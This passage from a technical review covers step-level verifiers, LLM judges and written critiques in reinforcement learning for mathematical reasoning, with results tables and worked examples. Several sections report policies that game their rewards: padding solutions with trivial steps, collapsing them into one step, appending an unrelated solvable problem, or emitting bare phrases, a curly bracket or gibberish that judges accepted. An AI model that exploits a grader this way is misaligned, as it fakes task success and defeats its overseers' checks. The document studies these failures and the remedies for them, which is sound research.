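Selective advantage changes the update instead of the reward. It starts with the GRPO advantage $A_i$ of solution $i$, based on the final verdict, and keeps it only for steps whose verdict agrees with its sign:

$$A_{i,j} = \begin{cases} A_i & \text{if } A_i \ge 0 \text{ and step } j \text{ is correct, or } A_i < 0 \text{ and step } j \text{ is incorrect,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

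If Tim's $42 solution has an advantage of −1, steps 2 to 4 keep the −1, but step 1 gets 0.

The third method, called global step reward, comes from the earlier paper *RL Tango* (2025). Each step of a solution with $K_i$ steps earns $c_j/K_i$, where $c_j$ is 1 for a correct step and −1 for an incorrect one. The advantage of a token in step $k$ is

$$0.8\,A_i + 0.2\sum_{j=k}^{K_i}\frac{c_j/K_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

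where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the step rewards across the whole group of solutions.

Selective advantage scored highest, at 44.0% on the three benchmarks. The global step reward reached 41.2%, about the same as the 41.1% from final verdicts alone. Adding the share of correct steps scored lowest of the four. Step verdicts therefore added at most three points, and they gave the policy new ways to earn reward without getting better at mathematics.

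### How the policy exploited the rewards

The policy trained with the reward that counts correct steps learned to write more of them. Tim's $42 solution has one correct step out of four and a wrong final answer, so it earns 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.1. If the policy splits step 1 into nine steps (Tim has a cable package, the package has a monthly price, the price is $60, and so on) and the verifier accepts them all, nine of the 12 steps are correct. The reward then rises to 0.4 × 9/12 = 0.3, even though the final answer is still $42.

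GRPO magnifies the difference in reward. If a group contains three of the original solutions and one padded one, the mean reward is 0.15 and the standard deviation is about 0.087. The padded solution gets an advantage of +1.7, and each of the others gets −0.6. The policy therefore learns to pad, whereas with an answer check it would have learned nothing from this group.

The policy also padded correct solutions, although padding gains nothing when the verifier already accepts a solution's steps. In one of the paper's examples, the policy reaches the right answer to a problem about number bases in 19 steps at update 80 and in 39 steps at update 270. Many of the additional steps only restate the notation. Selective advantage had the same problem without a penalty on the number of steps. As solutions grew longer, the verifier marked few of their steps wrong, so almost every step in an approved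 solution kept its positive advantage.

The global step reward pushed the policy in the opposite direction, toward fewer steps. *RL Tango* divides each solution's reward by its number of steps so that the policy won't favour longer or shorter solutions, but subtracting the mean brings the bias back. Suppose three solutions have four correct steps each, a fourth puts the same reasoning into a single correct step, and each solution's step rewards add up to 1. The mean of the group's 13 step rewards is 4/13, or about 0.31, so the single step is 0.69 above the mean and each of the others is 0.06 below it. After division by the standard deviation of 0.20, the one-step solution gets +3.5, while the first step of each longer solution gets −1.2, the sum over its four steps. The final verdicts are all the same, so this difference alone decides the update. Without a penalty, ScalePRM's policy ended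 up writing whole solutions as one step.

The most damaging exploit did not depend on step rewards. Without a rule on answer format, the policy attempted the given problem and then appended an unrelated one that it could solve. On a problem about how long a walk takes, the policy answered 2.5 instead of the correct 204 minutes, then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2, and the verifier gave it full reward. Test accuracy fell almost to zero. The team stopped this by requiring exactly one answer with no text after it, which a program can enforce without a verifier.

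### Training the verifier alongside the policy

These exploits persist partly because the verifier stays fixed while the policy changes. *RL Tango* trains both models. Its verifier, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, writes an assessment of each step and a final verdict. It is trained without step labels and is rewarded when its verdict matches the answer check. The policy is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as in ScalePRM, and is updated three times for each verifier update.

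The policy's reward still comes mainly from the answer check. With GRPO, the step rewards start with a weight of 0.1, which decays to 0.001 during training. The team chose this schedule to reduce exploitation late in training. It may explain why they don't report the collapse into one-step solutions that the ScalePRM team saw with a constant weight of 0.2.

After 200 updates, the policy averaged 46.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for GRPO with answer checks alone. Two other reinforcement-learning algorithms showed similar gains. The policy matched plain GRPO's 200-update result after only 60 updates, but this comparison excludes the computation used to train the verifier and write its critiques.

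The verifier was not very good at finding errors. Its ProcessBench F1 was 43.9, well below that of the Qwen team's scoring verifier trained on PRM800K. Training it was still essential. In a smaller experiment, where 1.5-billion-parameter models had to join the last letters of words, the policy with a frozen verifier made no progress for 20 updates and finished below plain GRPO, so inaccurate step rewards can be worse than none.

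The nine-point gain also depends on a weak baseline. ScalePRM's run with ground-truth rewards used the same base policy and algorithm as *RL Tango* and averaged 45.2% on the same five benchmarks, almost as high as *RL Tango* with its verifier. The ScalePRM policy had first imitated another model's solutions, which gave it a much better start, and it sampled 16 solutions per problem instead of five. Choices like these changed the result about as much as the verifier did.

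*RL Tango* doesn't test a verifier that judges steps without writing critiques, so its results can't isolate the effect of critiques. The closest comparison is with PRIME, an earlier method that trains a scoring PRM alongside the policy. PRIME averaged 44.8% and *RL Tango* 49.5% in a longer run. But PRIME's verifier was trained with supervised learning and *RL Tango*'s with reinforcement learning, and StepWiser's experiments showed that this difference alone can account for ten points or more of F1.

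Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, also found that a verifier should learn from the current policy's work. They used checkable answers to train a language model to reason about solutions and judge them, then rewarded the policy according to how this judge compared several of the policy's solutions. These rewards worked better than those from a scoring reward model or a rule-based answer check. A judge trained on the policy's own solutions also outperformed GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that was only prompted to judge.

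### Judges that accept empty answers

Many training runs give a language model the simpler job of deciding whether the policy's answer matches a reference answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), a different team from GenPRM's, describe a serious weakness they discovered when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was marking correct.

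The team then tested ten such responses, including a blank space and a colon, on five sets of questions. The table shows the share each judge accepted.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier, 1.5 billion parameters | 9.7% | 87.0% |
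| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

These are older models, and current ones may do better. In reinforcement learning, a verifier's worst case matters more than its average, because the policy needs to find only one response that the verifier wrongly rewards.

Having the judge write out its reasoning didn't reliably protect it. With written reasoning and a vote over five attempts, Qwen2.5-72B's average rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but the 7-billion-parameter version's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. Removing the question from the prompt helped far more. On GSM8K, it cut the larger model's rate from 87.6% to zero. This may be because a judge that sees the question starts solving it, then compares the reference answer with its own solution instead of the policy's response.

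The team's remedy was to add training examples with yes-or-no labels. They took the first sentence of each of 20,000 model-written solutions, labelled it "no", and added these to 160,000 ordinary examples. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on this data accepted the empty responses 0.1% of the time on average and agreed with human judgements as well as before. The ten test phrases were not in the training data, so the judge had learned something more general than a list of phrases to reject. It is less clear whether it would withstand a policy that searches for new phrases to fool it.

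Huang and colleagues found that a verifier can become more accurate and easier to exploit at the same time. In their setup, an answer-checking program judged each response first, and a language model rechecked only the rejections. When the language model was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that had not been fine-tuned to verify, the policy reached 57.3% on six benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when trained with the program alone. Fine-tuning the model to verify made its judgements on a fixed test set more accurate, but the policy trained with it peaked at only 55.6%. After about 450 updates, the policy's reward rose sharply while its accuracy, as judged by GPT-4o, fell. The policy had learned to output a single curly bracket or a long stretch of gibberish, which the verifier accepted as correct.

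Huang and colleagues saw no such collapse with xVerify, a 3-billion-parameter verifier that gives its judgement without writing any reasoning. Its average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. They recommend verifiers of this kind because, they argue, misleading text in a response can lead a verifier that writes out its reasoning to the wrong verdict. Their evidence is only suggestive, because xVerify also differs from the other verifiers in size and training data.

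This recommendation and ScalePRM concern different tasks, which explains why they seem to conflict. A verifier that compares two answers usually has little to work out, so writing out its reasoning adds chances for error with little benefit. Judging an entire solution without a reference requires some mathematics, and the verifier benefits from having space to do it.

When answers are complicated, a verifier needs some ability even to match them. Aggarwal and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on problems whose answers are objects such as matrices and piecewise functions. Its average score over several benchmarks rose from 13.3% to 16.3% with a rule-based check and to 31.8% with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier. With General-Verifier, the small model in the table above, it fell to 9.5%. On competition problems with mostly numerical answers, the same three verifiers produced results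 within two points of each other.

### Why large runs check final answers

Experiments like these last a few hundred updates. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a much longer run, in which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 updates of 512 responses each, or about 5.3 million responses. A policy that can find an exploit in 100 updates would have had plenty of time to find one in that run. DeepSeek rewarded only correct final answers, passed test cases and proper formatting, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

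The report gives three reasons for avoiding neural reward models on reasoning tasks: policies exploit them in large-scale training, retraining them takes a lot of computation, and they complicate the process. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's decisions, DeepSeek tried process reward models early on. It dropped them partly because general reasoning doesn't divide neatly into steps and it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.

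DeepSeek used reward models for tasks where no answer could be checked. R1's second stage of reinforcement learning had 1,700 updates, but it used the reward models for general helpfulness and safety only in the last 400, because the model learned to exploit them when they were used for longer. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published a month before R1, describes training a reward model on written reasoning as well as final scores, in the hope of making it harder to exploit.

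A step-level verifier may also add less than expected when training already checks final answers. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) shows that when solutions in a group begin with the same text, GRPO effectively gives that shared beginning a reward based on how its continuations turn out. This reward resembles a Monte Carlo label, and the training produces it without extra work.

Practice changed somewhat in 2026, mostly in how models check answers and in tasks that have no answer to check. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a large open model, describes using language models to verify science and mathematics answers. In a test of 450 updates, this improved results by an average of 2.0% over a rule-based program. For tasks without checkable answers, the project used a generative reward model that compares each response with a fixed reference. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains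 a model to predict how software environments respond to an agent's actions. Its reward is weighted 90% on a language model's ratings and 10% on a program's yes-or-no check, which the team included to limit exploitation.

Step verdicts are still uncommon as rewards for mathematical reasoning. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (July 2026) observed that recent studies of reinforcement learning with checkable answers almost always reward only the final answer. *VeriGate* (2026) proposes using step scores only when every solution in a group gets the same result from the answer check. In those groups the answer check provides no training signal, so step scores can supply one without competing with a more reliable reward.

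Policies can still exploit the verifier on tasks with no answer to check. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that judges scoring responses against a list of criteria are often imprecise and don't change during training, so policies learn to exploit them. One way to limit this is to check a sample of responses more carefully. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a language model's reward rose while its accuracy fell. A correction based on audits of some of its responses reversed the decline, and the audits needed only to record whether each response was correct.

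## Reinforcement-learning experiments where the policy reads the critique

The ScalePRM verifier explained each step before judging a solution, but the policy it trained received only a 1 or a 0. The alternative is to put the written critique in the policy's prompt. GRPO still accepts only numbers, so the text has to affect the update indirectly. It can help the policy write a better second attempt, which earns its own reward, or it can change the token probabilities that the policy learns to match.

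### Groups in which every attempt fails

Suppose the policy makes four attempts at Tim's problem and all of them end at $42. All four rewards are 0, so every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group. The same would be true if three attempts had misread the problem and the fourth had made a mistake only in the final subtraction.

Now suppose the policy reads a critique of one attempt, accounts for the word "each", and revises its answer to $34. If the revision replaces that attempt, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Each failed attempt gets an advantage of −0.58 and the revision gets +1.73, so training pushes the policy toward the revision and away from the three failed attempts.

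Groups in which every attempt fails are common on hard problems. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, four independent attempts all fail 81% of the time and eight all fail 66% of the time.

### Critique-GRPO

*Critique-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen2.5-7B-Base stopped improving after about 120 updates of ordinary GRPO, even with eight times as many problems. The trained model still failed all four attempts on 29% of its training problems. When it was asked to revise those failed solutions using a step-by-step critique from GPT-4o, 36% of the revisions were correct, compared with 2% when it was told only that its solution was wrong. GPT-4o gave a usable critique for only 60% of the solutions, so the critiques led to correct revisions for about 22% of all the failed solutions.

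Critique-GRPO builds this kind of revision into training:

1. The policy writes seven solutions to a problem.
2. A critic, usually GPT-4o, assesses each solution step by step. If its verdict disagrees with the answer check, it has to write a new critique.
3. If all seven solutions are wrong, the policy revises them with the critiques in its prompt. The trainer keeps one revision, preferably a correct one. (The paper's pseudocode revises every solution, even when some are correct.)
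4. The policy trains on the seven original solutions and the revision, with rewards from the answer check.

In step 4, the trainer treats the revision as if the policy had written it from the problem alone, because no critique will be available at test time. Without the critique, some of the revision's tokens may be very unlikely. The team therefore replaces GRPO's usual probability ratio with $\pi/(\pi+0.1)$, where $\pi$ is the token's current probability. This makes the size of a token's update proportional to

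$$\frac{0.1\,\pi}{(\pi+0.1)^2},$$

which is largest at $\pi = 0.1$. A token with a probability of 10% gets almost three times the weight of one with 90%, so the update concentrates on the parts of the revision that the policy finds unfamiliar.

The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Every method used 4,000 training problems and eight solutions per problem. Dr. GRPO is a version of GRPO that leaves out some terms that bias the update.

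| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.2% | 63.8% |
| Dr. GRPO | 42.7% | 64.5% |
| Critique-GRPO, verdict only | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| Critique-GRPO, verdict and correct answer | 45.3% | 66.3% |
| Critique-GRPO, step-by-step critique | 47.1% | 68.3% |

Dr. GRPO is the better baseline, since Critique-GRPO drops the same terms. Step-by-step critiques beat it by an average of 4.4 points on the older model and 3.8 on the newer one, Qwen3-8B. But the average gives each benchmark equal weight, and AMC has only 40 problems and AIME only 30. For the older model, nine more correct answers on AMC and two more on AIME account for 3.7 of the 4.4 points. The average gain on the other six benchmarks is 1.0 point for the older model and 1.7 for Qwen3-8B.

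Much of the gain also depends on how the update weights the revisions. Adding one randomly chosen revision to each group raised the older model's average by 0.6 points, preferring correct revisions added another 0.7, and the new ratio added a further 3.1. Timing also mattered, since the model reached only 43.2% when Zhang and colleagues ran GRPO to the end before fine-tuning it on successful revisions.

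### Feedback only after a complete failure

In *MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), the policy gets feedback only when all eight of its attempts at a problem fail. GPT-4o comments on the attempts in pairs, then merges its comments into one short list of mistakes and fixes. It is instructed not to give the final answer or a full solution. The policy then makes eight new attempts with this list in a fixed slot at the start of its reasoning. If those all fail too, it gets a second round of feedback.

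If feedback raises the chance of success from 1% to 10%, the chance that at least one of the eight new attempts succeeds rises from 8% to 57%. When some succeed and others fail, GRPO works as usual. When all eight succeed, the rewards tie again, this time at 1. MulFeRL then pairs each success with a failure from the previous round and trains the policy to prefer the success, as it would with a preference label. If every round fails, it skips the problem. (*EnGRICH* uses a similar guided revision to train a verifier whose sampled judgements are all wrong.)

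Unlike Critique-GRPO, MulFeRL keeps the feedback in the policy's context while the policy learns from the new attempts. The results suggest that the policy still gets better at solving problems alone, although this training could in principle have taught it only to follow feedback. The reported scores are averages over five runs on eight benchmarks, with no outside feedback at test time.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
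|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6% | 61.2% |
| SDPO (self-distillation) | 38.8% | 61.5% |
| RLTF-FM (also learns to predict the feedback) | 39.1% | 62.8% |
| Critique-GRPO | 42.8% | 63.7% |
| Imitating GPT-4o | 44.1% | 66.2% |
| MulFeRL | 46.3% | 68.4% |

Li and colleagues used the same base models, the same 4,000 problems and GPT-4o as the critic for all the methods that use feedback. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.6 points, so run-to-run noise does not explain MulFeRL's lead. The table is also an independent test of Critique-GRPO, which beat GRPO by 3.3 and 2.4 points. With the older model, its lead over GRPO on AMC was 3.5 points, compared with 20 in the Critique-GRPO paper.

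MulFeRL can write 24 solutions to a hard problem and GRPO writes eight, so some of MulFeRL's gain could come from the extra attempts. A control version of MulFeRL was trained with feedback that gave only the verdict, which kept the extra attempts but removed the diagnosis. It scored 43.1% and 64.4%, although it also had a verdict and a retry at test time. The extra attempts therefore explain up to about half of MulFeRL's gain over GRPO, and the written diagnosis probably explains the rest.

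### Self-distillation

Self-distillation can use a critique without a second attempt. One copy of the model, the student, sees only the problem. Another copy, the teacher, also sees feedback on the student's solution. The student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to each token. This is equivalent to a policy update in which every token has its own advantage:

$$A_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

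where $x$ is the problem, $c$ is the feedback and $y_t$ is the student's token at position $t$. Suppose the student gave the wrong bundle price in step 2 of Tim's solution a probability of 0.6, and the critique lowers it to 0.03. Its advantage is ln 0.05, or about −3.0. If the critique leaves the probabilities in step 1 unchanged, the advantages there are 0. GRPO would have given both steps the same advantage.

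Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, tested which kind of feedback works best. They kept the student (Qwen3-1.7B), the loss and the settings fixed, and gave the teacher either a reference solution or a step-by-step critique. QwQ-32B wrote the critiques with access to the reference solution. The student had solved each of the 282 training problems in fewer than five of 16 attempts. Average accuracy reached 19.7% with GRPO, 30.6% with reference solutions and 35.8% with critiques.

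These figures come from only 30 test problems, which were also used to pick the best checkpoint for each measure. The gap between critiques and reference solutions is less than two problems. The gap to GRPO is larger, but the teacher ran with a thinking mode that the student lacked, so feedback was not the only difference.

Within individual solutions, even correct steps got negative advantages when the teacher was given a reference solution, because the reference worded them differently. Critiques worked best when they copied the correct steps, replaced the first wrong step with a right one, and continued from there. When a critique approved a correct solution without copying it, the solution's steps got negative advantages. When a critique quoted the wrong step before correcting it, the teacher tended to repeat the mistake, and the update reinforced it. In these examples, the teacher responded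 to wording it could copy at least as much as to the explanation.

SDPO may have done no better than GRPO in the MulFeRL comparison because its teacher saw the student's failed solution along with GPT-4o's feedback and could have copied the errors. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes another form of self-distillation, in which the model writes a new solution after reading the feedback, then learns from that solution without the feedback in its prompt. This method avoids scoring the failed attempt token by token.

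### What step labels can do without text

A tie between rewards can also be broken without any text. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Step-KTO*, train a policy on yes-or-no marks for each step and for the final answer. They extend a method called KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad and so doesn't depend on differences within a group. It makes good responses more likely than they are under a fixed reference model, and bad ones less likely. *Step-KTO* adds a second loss that does the same for steps:

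$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Step-KTO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{step}}.$$

If all four attempts at Tim's problem fail, the step marks still raise the probability of step 1 and lower that of steps 2 to 4. Lin and colleagues report higher accuracy on MATH-500 than strong baselines, and better intermediate steps. Groups in which every attempt fails are therefore a reason to use richer feedback than outcome labels, but that feedback need not be critiques.

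As in the combination-lock example, though, step marks show where the error is but not how to fix it, so the policy still has to find $16 by sampling. That is easy if it already writes $16 one time in five. A critique has a clearer advantage when the policy would almost never find the right step by itself.

### Explanations or corrected solutions

In Critique-GRPO and MulFeRL, the loss covers only solutions that the policy wrote. The critique affects training by changing what the policy writes, so it could help simply by giving away the answer. In the Critique-GRPO paper's example, GPT-4o reviews the policy's steps, then outlines the correct method and states the final answer. Kara and Ersoy's critic goes further and writes out the rest of the solution.

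Giving the policy only the correct answer doesn't seem to be enough. In Critique-GRPO, step-by-step critiques beat the correct answer alone by 1.8 points on the older model and 2.0 on the newer one, although three AIME problems account for most of the gap on the older model. Critiques three times as long did slightly worse. MulFeRL's gains are better evidence that explaining the mistake helps, since its critic isn't allowed to reveal the answer. But a list of fixes can still contain much of a corrected solution, and neither paper separates the effect of explaining a mistake from that of advising how to fix it.

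Some of the benefit may also come from GPT-4o's knowledge, whether or not the policy receives it as critiques. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the same models to imitate GPT-4o's outputs, with about the same amount of GPT-4o usage, and got about two-thirds of MulFeRL's gain over GRPO. Experiments in which the policy's own base model writes the critiques rule out this explanation. Qwen3-8B reached 68.1% with Critique-GRPO when it critiqued its own solutions with the correct answers in view, almost the same as with GPT-4o. Without the answers it reached 66.1%, still above GRPO's 63.8%. With MulFeRL, Qwen3-4B reached 65.6% on its own feedback. The critic does have to be competent. With feedback from a 1.7-billion-parameter model, MulFeRL reached only 61.3%, level with GRPO.

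Deliberately wrong critiques are a more direct test. When Zhang and colleagues swapped "correct" and "incorrect" in the critiques' conclusions, the policy's outputs became erratic and its accuracy fell. The result shows that the verdict has to be right, but it doesn't test the explanation. Li and colleagues corrupted the explanations, but only at test time. They gave models trained with MulFeRL, but without the fixed feedback slot, one retry after different kinds of feedback.

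| Feedback before the retry | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback and no retry | 43.9% | 66.8% |
| Verdict only | 44.6% | 67.2% |
| Full feedback | 48.6% | 70.2% |
| Feedback with a corrupted diagnosis | 41.5% | 64.7% |
| Feedback based on the opposite verdict | 40.6% | 63.9% |

Adding a good diagnosis to a bare verdict raised scores by 3 to 4 points, while a corrupted diagnosis left both models with lower scores than if they had not tried again. The models evidently use the feedback's description of the error. But they had trained on sound feedback, and a policy that saw corrupted diagnoses throughout training might learn to ignore them. Training on critiques with correct verdicts but explanations taken from other problems would show how much of the gain depends on the explanation.

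## Audits of critiques: right verdicts for wrong reasons

A policy that reads a critique relies on its reasons, but generative reward models are often trained only on whether the verdict is correct. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) gives an example in which a user writes that a presentation went terribly. One response offers sympathy, with some advice in a bulleted list. The other explains the physiology of anxiety and tells the user to practise more. The reward model correctly prefers the first response, but only because bullet points are easier to scan. If the reward depends on the preference label alone, this critique receives the same reward as one that prefers the response for its sympathy.

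### How often a guess earns the reward

Suppose a reward model finds a sound reason for its verdict in 60% of cases and guesses in the rest. With two responses to choose from, half its guesses are right. Its verdicts are then correct 80% of the time, and a quarter of the correct ones are guesses. More generally, if the model has a sound reason with probability $k$ and a guess succeeds with probability $g$, the share of guesses among its correct verdicts is

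$$\frac{(1-k)\,g}{k+(1-k)\,g}.$$

The table keeps $k$ at 60% and changes the task.

| Task | Chance that a guess is right | Guesses among correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better of two responses | 1 in 2 | 25% |
| Find the first error in eight steps, or report none | 1 in 9 | 7% |
| Give a whole number from 0 to 999 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.07% |

A verifier that accepts or rejects a whole mathematical solution is as likely to guess correctly as one that compares two responses. In mathematics, the trainer can make guessing harder by asking the verifier to identify the first wrong step. The trainer can't ask for a more demanding verdict from a verifier that compares responses, because a preference has only two possible values.

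Training can still discourage guessing even when it rewards lucky guesses. Suppose the reward model writes eight critiques of one pair. Four are sound and reach the right verdict. The other four are unsound, and two of them reach the right verdict by luck. GRPO gives each of the six right verdicts an advantage of +0.58 and each of the two wrong ones −1.73. The two lucky critiques are rewarded as much as the sound ones, but the four unsound critiques average −0.58, so training discourages guessing, though more slowly than if every unsound critique were penalized.

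Shortcuts are more dangerous than guesses. Suppose the longer response is the correct choice in 65% of comparisons, and a small model that tries to check the facts reaches the right verdict only 60% of the time. Outcome rewards will then teach the model to favour length.

### Human studies of model-written critiques

Before reward models of this kind became common, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to criticise summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including in summaries that other people had written to be misleading. The team also compared how well a model could tell good answers from bad ones with how well it could describe what was wrong. Even large models seemed able to detect faults that their critiques left out.

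A model that gives the right verdict with a poor reason may have detected the real fault and written about something else, rather than guessed. Outcome rewards still reinforce the poor reason, which matters if anyone will read it.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT models trained to find bugs in code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than people paid to review the code. The models also invented bugs, which could mislead reviewers into making mistakes. Teams of a person and a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer. People can thus filter out many invented bugs, but only by reading every critique. In the audits of 2026, a language model does most of that reading and compares each critique with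 a set of reference reasons.

### Three audits of preference verdicts

All three audits use HelpSteer3, a dataset in which human annotators compared pairs of responses and explained their choices. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to measure how much each model's critique overlapped with the human one. They found that 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's own correct verdicts came with unsound critiques, as did 44.2% of those from RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter reward model.

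These figures are shares of correct verdicts, not of all verdicts. Combining them with each model's accuracy on HelpSteer3 gives the share of unsound critiques that still ended in the right verdict. This calculation assumes that every wrong verdict had an unsound critique, which the audit found was almost always true.

| Model | Correct verdicts | Unsound critiques among correct verdicts | Correct verdicts among unsound critiques |
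|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.1% | 26.1% | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.4% | 33.6% | 58% |
| RM-R1, 7 billion parameters | 65.0% | 44.2% | 45% |

The figures in the last column are close to what coin flips would produce. Some of the verdicts behind Claude's 58% may have rested on good but unstated reasons, or on reasons that the annotators didn't mention.

The same team also had models solve MATH-500 problems and found very few right answers with invalid reasoning. That result concerns solutions, not critiques, so it doesn't show that mathematics verifiers give sound reasons. The ProcessBench count of false-positive solutions on MATH also suggests that such solutions are more common than the team found.

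Lai and colleagues used a different reference. For each HelpSteer3 pair, they used Gemini 3 Pro to merge the annotators' comments into one explanation. Two other benchmarks had only preference labels, so they gave Gemini 3 Pro the label and had it write a justification for the winning response. They then used Gemini 3 Pro to check whether each model's critique identified the decisive reason in the reference. The table shows the share of correct verdicts whose critiques did not.

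| Model | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 11.7% | 3.4% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.4% | 4.8% | 8.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 12.5% | 5.1% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| RM-R1, 32 billion parameters (DeepSeek-distilled) | 50.7% | 25.0% | 46.5% |
| RRM-32B | 59.0% | 36.7% | 62.4% |

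Stronger models did much better, although their verdicts were only slightly more accurate. On HelpSteer3, GPT-5 with reasoning chose the right response 76.0% of the time and RRM-32B 74.7%. The absolute rates vary considerably between audits. In this audit, 12.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct HelpSteer3 verdicts had unsound critiques, compared with 26.1% in the other audit. Gemini 3 Pro's rates are the least trustworthy, because it wrote the reference reasons and then judged whether its own critiques matched them.

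*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares models' reasons with human reasons point by point. GPT-5 split the human comments on each of 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs into three to seven specific points. Each tested model had to give its five most important reasons, and another model matched these to the human points, using each reason at most once. The score, called rationale consistency, is the share of human points matched, with partial credit for partial matches.

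In one example, a user wants advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. The annotators noted that one response omitted the game's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, while the other left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the second response, but o3's critique included three of these four points and o3-mini's included none. The o3-mini critique listed the emojis and the heading "Under 100 Characters" as strengths without checking the length.

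Across the whole benchmark, o3-mini and o3 were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models recovered only about 40% of the human points. Models scored worse here than in *R-Align*, partly because the measure is stricter. A critique can pass the *R-Align* audit by naming the decisive reason, but it needs every human point for full marks on this benchmark.

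### How far to trust the auditors

Wang, Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand and tested their auditors on them. The table shows how many of the auditors' judgements were right.

| Auditor | Without the human critique | Comparing core arguments with the human critique |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 49.0% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.5% | 73.5% |

A language model clearly judged critiques poorly unless it had the human critique to compare against. The sample is too small to conclude much more. GPT-5-mini, which the team later used in training, judged 42 of 49 critiques correctly, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 93%.

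GPT-4o-mini's score of 26.5% is far below chance, possibly because it approved nearly every critique and only about 13 of the 49 were sound. If so, an auditor that rejected every critique would have scored 73.5%, six examples behind GPT-5-mini.

Lai and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Pro's audits with human judgments on 53 correct verdicts by Qwen3-14B and report an F1 of 0.90. They estimate that about 60% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts have sound critiques. If F1 here measures the detection of sound critiques, an auditor that approved every critique would score about 0.75, so Gemini 3 Pro does better than that. However, the comparison doesn't cover the two benchmarks where Gemini 3 Pro generated the reference reasons from the label.

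The rationale-consistency scores barely changed when DeepSeek-R1 replaced a Qwen model as the matcher ($R^2$ = 0.983). This agreement between the two models doesn't show that either matches human judgment. The team did read 93 of GPT-5's lists of points and found them faithful to the annotators' comments.

A faithful list can still be incomplete. In one HelpSteer3 conversation in the paper, a user insists that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. Both responses discuss Geoffrey Howe, one of her ministers. An annotator pointed out that Hurd's first name was Douglas. The user probably meant Douglas Hurd, another Thatcher minister. GPT-5 discarded the annotator's remark as extraneous because it didn't criticise either response. A model that correctly faulted both responses for overlooking Douglas Hurd would therefore get no credit for doing so.

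Lai and colleagues acknowledge that several valid reasons can support the same verdict, but argue that this matters little because strong models rarely fail their audit. That argument is weakened by the fact that a strong model wrote the reference reasons. The failure rates in all three audits are best read as rates of disagreement with a reference. They are more useful for comparing models, or one model before and after training, than for estimating how often critiques are wrong.

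### What training on verdicts does to the reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one with rewards for correct verdicts alone and the other with rewards that also depended on the reasons. Verdict accuracy rose almost identically in both during training, but the reasons diverged.

| Rationale consistency | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.1% | 23.9% |
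| Trained on verdicts alone | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

Training on verdicts alone lowered agreement with human reasons by about a sixth on HelpSteer3 and by almost a third on creative writing, where a different group of annotators had supplied the reasons. Rewarding reasons produced a large gain on HelpSteer3, the source of the training data, but a gain of only 1.4 points on creative writing.

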